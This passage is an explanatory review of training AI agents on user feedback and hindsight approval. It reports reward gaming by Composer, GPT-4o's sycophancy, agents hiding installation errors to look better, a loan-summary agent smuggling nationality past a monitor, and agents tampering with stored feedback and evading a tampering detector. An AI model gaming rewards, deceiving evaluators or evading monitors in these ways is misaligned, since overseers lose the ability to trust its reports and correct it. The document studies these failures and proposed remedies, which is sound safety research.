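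Composer also learned to game the rewards. Jackson and colleagues had been discarding attempts in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer began making broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting. They fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer started asking questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so the agent earns more by asking, even if the request was clear. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if the team hadn't changed the reward.

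Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people who are trying to get something done will notice. This is plausible for bad code, but in both cases the agent had found a way to avoid being judged. The team caught the second case by monitoring how often the agent edited.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most users currently react within an hour of an edit. An edit that a user keeps for that hour can still contain a bug that someone finds a month later. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a complete result.

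Meta has trained a chatbot on a much simpler reaction, the heart that users can attach to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. They then added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Live users gave hearts 9.7% more often when the new score had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more often when it had a weight of 0.3.

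Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase would mean about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The helpfulness score fell further as hearts got more weight, and safety scores fell too. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and with too much weight on hearts, it began ending messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so the reward model had probably learned that goodbyes get hearts.

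Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with users staying. Users whose first-day reactions to messages included a 10-percentage-point larger share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot will both send more hearts and come back more, so this doesn't show that a chatbot can retain users by earning more hearts.

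An earlier system used signs of engagement directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes reward models for the chatbot app Chai, with data on 50 million partial conversations. The data included how many more messages the user sent, whether they asked for a different response, and any star rating. The number of further messages is hard to interpret, because a user may keep writing out of enjoyment or because the chatbot still hasn't understood.

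### High ratings before the regret

Buyers in the RLHS user study rated a misleading assistant highly until they learned what they had bought. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar pattern in more personal decisions. It analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

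The study looked for three risks. An assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might replace the user's value judgements with its own, for example by declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over personal actions, for example by writing all of the user's romantic messages. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

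Sharma and colleagues also classified over 500,000 additional conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Where users appeared to have acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and then come back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Where users had adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up ratings stayed above average.

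The classifier used expressions of regret, among other signs, to find harmful actions. Someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to press thumbs-up, so the method itself produces part of the drop in ratings. This weakens the evidence that people approve of bad help until they act on it. Suppose 100 people send a message that doesn't reflect their values and 20 of them return to complain. The classifier will mostly find those 20, and we can infer little about the other 80 from their ratings.

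The high ratings for false beliefs may also be partly a result of how the classifier identified those beliefs. The examples include users who told the assistant "you've opened my eyes" or thanked it for saving the day. If the classifier relied on such remarks, it selected grateful users, who would probably have given high ratings anyway.

The finding about risk doesn't have this problem, because the classifier could identify a risky answer without knowing how the user felt later. It is therefore better evidence that immediate ratings can reward harmful advice. But it doesn't show that users would have preferred the risky answer to a safer one, since they rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative.

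Sharma and colleagues tested that choice with a preference model, a network trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out risky answers and had the network choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Giving it more answers to choose from did not much change how often it chose a risky one. The network therefore favoured risky answers less than users' ratings might suggest, but using it to choose answers did little to prevent them.

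### Regretting a task that went well

An agent can also do what the user asked and still leave them wishing they had kept control. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students hand five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5. In the table, "Ask first" is how much they wanted the agent to get approval before acting.

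| Task | Success | Trust | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One pointed out that they had told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without mentioning it.

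Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it made no error. A reward for completed tasks would not capture this regret. The agent would score well for sending a decent email that the user would not have authorised, and would learn to keep sending such emails, even when they are wrong.

The evidence for regret is indirect because the students didn't rate how much they regretted handing over a task. The researchers inferred regret from their written comments. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. The email was sent from a test account and the documents were invented, so no student had been embarrassed in front of a real professor.

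The results for the desire for approval are clearer. This desire was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task, including the coursework file check, which the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes. In that check, the agent only recommended a file, and the student could look at it before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the desire for approval depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

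A designer could reward the agent for asking before it acts, but the reward would have to depend on the action. Composer shows what can happen when an agent can safely avoid blame by asking questions. Most of these students wanted the agent to ask before sending an email but would have found a question unnecessary before a file search.

### The model that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

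The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher and another new signal scores it 0.2 higher. Adding either new signal leaves the honest answer ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1.

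OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is a reasonable aim, but neither statement explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. The company also didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

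### Asking whether it was worth the time

Social media companies have dealt with this problem for longer. Their recommendation systems mostly learn from clicks, likes and viewing time, which show what held people's attention. Some companies also ask users afterwards what they thought.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches made by the rules Meta had been using to guess people's interests, compared with 63.2% of those made by a model trained on the survey. When Meta used the model to help rank videos in a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

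These viewers answered straight after a video, so they could judge the video but not its effect on the rest of their evening. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three such questions in *Retentive Relevance*, using about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from a large platform in 18 countries. They tested how well the answers to each question helped predict whether the person would come back to watch videos the next day.

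| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | 78.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus "How likely or unlikely are you to return […] to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta found that people's answers about whether they would return helped predict whether they did, while their answers about whether a video had been worth their time did not. They conclude that a question about intentions is the better signal of whether people will stay. In a 14-day test, ranking videos by predicted intentions slightly increased visits and likes and reduced complaints about content.

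The table supports a different conclusion for a designer who wants people to be glad of how they spent their time. If "worth your time" doesn't predict whether people return, it may measure something that training on return visits would leave out, because people can return every day to something they think wastes their time.

The question may still be useful for training. Meta reports that ranking videos by answers about matching interests improved retention, even though those answers also barely helped to predict who would return. A person's answer about one video may predict little about what they do the next day, but changing every video in their feed could still affect them. Neither study followed people for long enough to find out whether they were later glad of the time they had spent.

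### People who never report back

All these signals come from users who did something. Let $y$ be 1 for a user whom the assistant served well and 0 for one whom it served badly, and let $p$ be the chance that the user reports back. With many users, the average among those who report differs from the true average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

Suppose an assistant serves 700 of 1,000 users well, and 10% of those 700 press a button to say so. Of the other 300, most give up and leave, and only 2% complain. The designer receives 70 good reports and 6 bad ones, and concludes that 92% of users are happy when only 70% are. Having a million users would not reduce this 22-point error if they reacted in the same way.

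Ratings can also be too low, because some people give feedback only when something is wrong. Sharma and colleagues note that rated conversations may over-represent problems. A designer who doesn't know which tendency is stronger can't tell whether the ratings are too high or too low overall.

Systems treat users' silence differently. Han and colleagues label every message without a heart as a negative example, although hardly any message gets one. Hearts are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding and personal writing, so the reward model may learn which people send hearts as well as which answers deserve them. Zhao and Jiang exclude conversations that end in ambiguous silence, and acknowledge that some of the users in them may have been dissatisfied.

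Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of their 20,000 conversations because the user never replied to the first answer. Some of these users had what they needed, and others had given up. If the assistant had served 80% of the remaining users well, the share served well among all 20,000 could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the silent users had what they needed.

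Survey researchers try to correct for missing answers by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond. If one group answers half as often as another, each of its answers counts twice as much. Bakhshi and colleagues did this using people's age, region, activity and time on the platform. The correction works if, within each group, people's opinions don't affect how likely they are to answer. If the 1,000 users in the example were all the same age and equally active, every report would get the same weight and the error would remain.

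Late feedback is especially likely to be missing. Sharma and colleagues point out that a user who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Their method looks at one conversation at a time, so it would also miss a user who complained in a new one. They found signs of harmful action in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, and regard their estimates of actual harm as lower bounds. A buyer whose television lacks 8K will probably complain to the shop rather than to the assistant, and a person who receives a break-up message written by an AI has no feedback button to press.

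A designer could learn more by contacting a random sample of users some weeks later, including those who had never reacted to anything. If 900 of 1,000 people answered and 70% of them were satisfied, the share satisfied in the whole sample would be between 63% and 73%, depending on how the other 100 felt. Direct questions may be most useful for people who leave little other data. In Bakhshi and colleagues' study, the question about returning helped rank users by how likely they were to return, and it helped more among less active users than among users as a whole.

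A later survey would still miss users who never found out that anything was wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. They would probably have said in a survey that the assistant had been a great help, so finding these cases requires checking what the assistant told them against the facts.

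## How an agent can earn approval in hindsight without deserving it

An agent trained on people's later judgements of its decisions can learn to keep them from finding out that it misled them. It can also change what people want, or spend many steps arranging a result that looks better than it is.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapted the standard preference formula to evaluators who see only part of an agent's work. The agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true return of $G(\vec s)$. The evaluator sees only some observations $\vec o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about what happened. If evaluators compare attempts by the return they expect under that belief, ordinary RLHF learns

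$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec o)}\,[G(\vec s')]$$

and the agent learns to maximise how good its work looks.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs two programs. The first always works and is worth 1. The second is worth 10 if the installation works and −5 if it fails. The assistant can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which makes the failure worth −6 instead of −5. If only the first program appears in the log, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have failed to install the second and hidden the failure.

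The table gives each policy's true value and the value the evaluator assigns to it. In the first case, the second installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second case, the installation works 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After the first program, the assistant | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
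|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries the second and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries the second and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try without hiding errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator. The evaluator values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 (the assistant stopped) and −5 (it failed and hid the errors), and an open failure at −4. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result.

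In the second case, the assistant should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But such a suspicious evaluator would take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so the assistant tries anyway and shows the errors. This leaves the user 3.5 worse off and shows only that the assistant has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: giving up real value so that the evaluator underestimates the agent less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

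The paper also proves that these two faults are the only ways to go wrong in its model. A policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two faults compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

More suspicion from the evaluator only sometimes prevents deception. In the first case, the assistant becomes honest once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five sixths. In the second, no level of suspicion is enough, because a hidden attempt always looks better than no attempt. If it fails, the log is the same as if the assistant had stopped, and if it succeeds, the log looks much better.

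Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem from their own, in which people mispredict what will happen after a conversation. Waiting for the outcome corrects a misprediction but may never reveal a hidden fact, such as the existence of the cheaper dishwasher in their experiments.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could put $B$ into the preference formula. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation task. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method chose the right policy in three of them. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons were also consistent with reward functions that would have led to a different policy.

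The corrected method failed in the first case from the table. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of successes with and without suppression. A reward function that gives a huge bonus to one kind and a matching penalty to the other fits every comparison. An agent trained on it could still learn to suppress errors, and collecting more comparisons would not prevent this.

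The correction also depends on describing people's beliefs properly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) offers a guarantee that holds only if the designer's model is broad enough to include the evaluator's actual beliefs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that such methods need known answers or measurable beliefs, which open-ended tasks seldom provide. It instead treats the agent and a monitor as players in a game where the monitor sees only part of what the agent does. It also warns that a fixed monitor remains vulnerable to more sophisticated deception.

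In Lang and colleagues' model, the problem would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves in general, even without seeing any individual attempt. No real evaluator meets both conditions, but it may help to tell evaluators how often the agent suppresses errors, as well as showing them longer logs.

### Changing the person who judges

An agent can also leave all the facts in view and change the person who judges them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the reward as $R_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$. If $\theta_H$ is the person's state at the end, training on their final verdict means maximising

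$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

The person at the end judges everything that happened, including what an earlier self would have refused.

In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes this at first and scores it at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at 100. The system makes three recommendations, and recommending nothing is always worth 0.

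| Whose preferences count | Value of three conspiracy recommendations | Main cost of judging this way |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | He can't change his mind |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Influence pays if it lasts long enough |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| All of them, acting only if every Bob prefers it to nothing | Ruled out | The system can seldom do anything |

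One argument for training an agent on a person's final judgement is that people refine what they want over time, so the later person judges best. Carroll and colleagues reply that this ignores why the person changed. They consider ordinary RLHF for language models similar, because people compare responses after reading them, and a response can flatter or persuade its reader. High ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs would also count in the assistant's favour.

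Judging by a person's earlier preferences isn't safe either. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and draw him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, although he now rates every day at −10.

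A designer could instead use the preferences that the person would have developed without the AI. Someone would have to estimate those preferences, and the AI would get no credit for improving on them, even though people often want a tutor or a therapist to do that.

The rule in the last row of the table requires the policy $\pi$ to satisfy $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})$ for every state $\theta$ that the person could reach, where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the standards of that state. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome, but in Bob's case it allows only doing nothing.

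Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either encourages questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that none of the eight is safe in every situation, but not how often real systems manipulate people.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which influences are bad. The numbers would be the same if the system recommended exercise, which Bob hates at first and later loves, and many people would welcome that influence. The designer has to decide whether to trust Bob's earlier or later judgement, which is another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong describes.

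### Being glad of a choice that was wrong

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that a person's later verdict should not always count, even when nobody has deceived or manipulated them. People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did, and this reasoning often works. Harman used it, for example, when she chose to work on a paper rather than see a film.

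Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to have a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable and won't depend on any false belief. She may even recognise that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Yet she would be mistaken to conclude now that she should have a child at fourteen.

The reasoning would be valid if you should now prefer whatever you can foresee reasonably preferring later, provided you won't be in a worse position to judge then. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because the aim of belief is always truth and a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. Harman rejects the principle for preferences because they can reasonably depend on whom we love and who we have become. The mother has a reason to prefer her actual life because she loves her child, but the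 fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have that reason.

If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. So being glad of a choice doesn't show that it was better than the alternative, which might have earned the same approval. Harman argues that this doesn't make both choices reasonable, because having a child at fourteen is still a mistake even though the girl would be glad of it.

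The cases are about life-changing decisions, and buying a television is unlikely to change someone in this way. The argument matters more for an assistant that advises people on careers or relationships, or that someone talks to every day for years. Such an assistant could be completely honest and still earn sincere approval for advice that was wrong at the time.

A stricter test would require both that the person would be glad if they made the choice and that they would regret it if they didn't. Harman notes that none of the cases refutes this test, but has doubts about it too and leaves the question open. The test would at least rule out advice when people would be glad of either choice. To apply it, a designer would need to know how the person would judge the decision in both futures, but only one of them will happen.

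### Rewarding each step by a forecast

An agent that works on a task for hours has more ways to earn a good verdict, because its early steps can change how someone will judge the later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as earning a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant to remove the incentive for such plans even when nobody can detect them.

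Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus everything it leads to. MONA chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only because the overseer expects each step to help. Later rewards don't flow back to earlier steps.

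Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.8, and the program later earns 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests or 1 for passing all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it rewards easy tests more, with a total of 1.8 compared with 1.5. MONA trains the first step only on the overseer's score, so it rewards thorough tests more. If the overseer had given both the same score, MONA would reward them equally.

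Farquhar and colleagues tested a task like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's language model, over ten training runs per method. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on tests it hadn't written. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it, which makes the size of the effect hard to generalise.

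In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. Another model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality. Both agents almost completely avoided penalties, but the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, its accuracy fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the change didn't affect its accuracy.

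The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention it before this training.

The third task was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original researchers' released results. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval in this task came from a policy that already behaved well, so these figures show what MONA can do with excellent forecasts but don't show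 whether people could provide them.

Heath then replaced that approval with a learned one, equal to the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus that of cheating. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so they may have learned too little either to cheat or to do the task as intended. The predictor also had to learn from examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating.

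### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol using a move that top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find such a move. Go has a perfect score, so missing such moves would have no benefit there. Where the score is unreliable, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or exploit a flaw in the score, and the overseer can't tell which. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

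MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the agent an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well, which is what the assistant in the television shop did. They recommend using other methods for that problem and keeping steps short enough for the overseer to judge.

The protection depends on how the overseer produces the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safest for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, but this restricts the agent most. Predicting how useful an action will be when the agent carries on is less restrictive and still fairly safe. Simulating the outcome is riskier, and using the real outcome in full amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. RLHS would fall towards the risky end of this ranking.

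In a test of one of the riskier options in the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. Although the agent was still trained on only one step at a time, it again learned to convey nationality, this time to the frozen copy. A short horizon therefore isn't enough to prevent this if the approval depends on an outcome the agent can influence.

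### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Decoupled approval protects the feedback in another way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider agents that can interfere with the feedback itself, for example by altering the place where the program stores the score. In each state, the policy independently draws two actions. The agent executes $a$ and asks for approval of $k$. If the answer that arrives is $\tilde d$, the policy changes by

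$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

This is COACH's update, applied to the action that the agent asked about.

Suppose an honest action deserves an approval score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent receives scores for actions chosen independently of the ones it takes. If it tampers half the time, the scores for both actions are 5 too high on average. Honesty then gets 6 and tampering gets 5, so the agent learns to be honest.

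Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could interfere with the blocks that stored their feedback. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. All the agents that used approval looked only one step ahead.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
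| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term rewards with approval of single actions, and decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained. The last row suggests that the remaining 6% was mostly accidental. Each figure is an average of only two or three training runs. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

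Decoupled approval's guarantee holds only if tampering raises the approval of every possible action by the same amount. An assistant whose charm adds one star to every rating would gain nothing from it. But an assistant that falsely convinces a buyer that a particular TV has 8K raises approval only for recommending that TV, so the error doesn't cancel. Decoupled approval therefore protects better against a judge who scores everything too high than against one who believes a specific lie.

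It also rules out ordinary hindsight, because the agent never executed $k$ and the overseer has to forecast or simulate the result.

### Before or after the outcome

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to know the outcome, because an agent can mislead people who have to predict it, but Farquhar and colleagues don't want approval to depend on actual outcomes, because an agent can learn to produce ones that only look good. Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS, the method Liang and colleagues propose, as a remedy for single-step faults. They argue that combining foresight feedback with other remedies for those faults will be safer for future superhuman systems.

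Each group compared the two kinds of judgement on a task that suited the kind it favoured. In the television shop, the relevant facts emerged only after the purchase, and the assistant couldn't change them. In the loan task, the outcome rewarded the agent for using information it was supposed to ignore. Both results can be right, but neither shows what to do when the facts emerge late and the agent can also influence the outcome.

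Suppose an honest action is worth $g$ more than a dishonest one, and the judge values the honest action correctly but overrates the dishonest one by $e$. Training favours honesty only if $e < g$, a rule that covers many cases. The error $e$ can be very different depending on whether the judge evaluates the actions before or after the outcome.

| Case | Advantage of honesty, $g$ | Error before the outcome | Error after the outcome |
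|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming that a set has 8K when none in the shop does | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Hiding errors when the installation works half the time | 0.5 | 0, if the judge reads the commands first and knows the odds | 1.5 |

The buyer should judge after delivery, because the shop assistant knows something that the buyer will find out later. The software evaluator should judge before the commands run, because the evaluator could understand the plan at that point, and the assistant controls the record of what happens next.

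Influence over people is harder to fit into the rule. The two Bobs disagree about the sign of $g$, so someone has to choose between their standards before anyone can measure the judge's error. Asking Bob before the system has influenced him at least gives his earlier objections some weight. Waiting carries much less of this risk for a buyer who wanted 8K all along.

The risk also depends on the training horizon, which is how far ahead the agent is trained to maximize reward. An agent that gets credit only for one piece of advice gains little from a scheme that takes fifty steps, so hindsight about that advice is safer than hindsight about a month of independent work. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if changing a person permanently raises the average reward, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile, however much reward is lost at first. But a short horizon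 can also encourage harm. Clickbait gets clicks now and erodes trust later, and a system trained to maximize only the next step's reward doesn't account for the lost trust.

A designer could combine the two approaches by training the agent on forecasts and using outcomes to score the forecasters. This would help an overseer who keeps believing false promises. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that skilled forecasters may learn to predict the flawed measure. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the summary.

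The outcomes therefore have to come from a source the agent can't influence, such as full inspections of randomly chosen cases. If inspections only correct the score, many are needed. In the first installation case, hiding errors appears 1 point better than trying openly, and a full inspection reduces that apparent advantage by an average of 1.5 points. Evaluators would have to inspect more than two thirds of attempts for trying openly to score higher on average. If they also subtracted 20 points for every hidden failure they found, inspecting one attempt in ten would be enough.

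Penalising an agent for hidden tampering works only while inspections keep finding it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering and penalised an agent whenever the network flagged it. The network had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent that was not in its training data. The agent trained against the network still learned to tamper, and in 46% of episodes it did so without being cut off.
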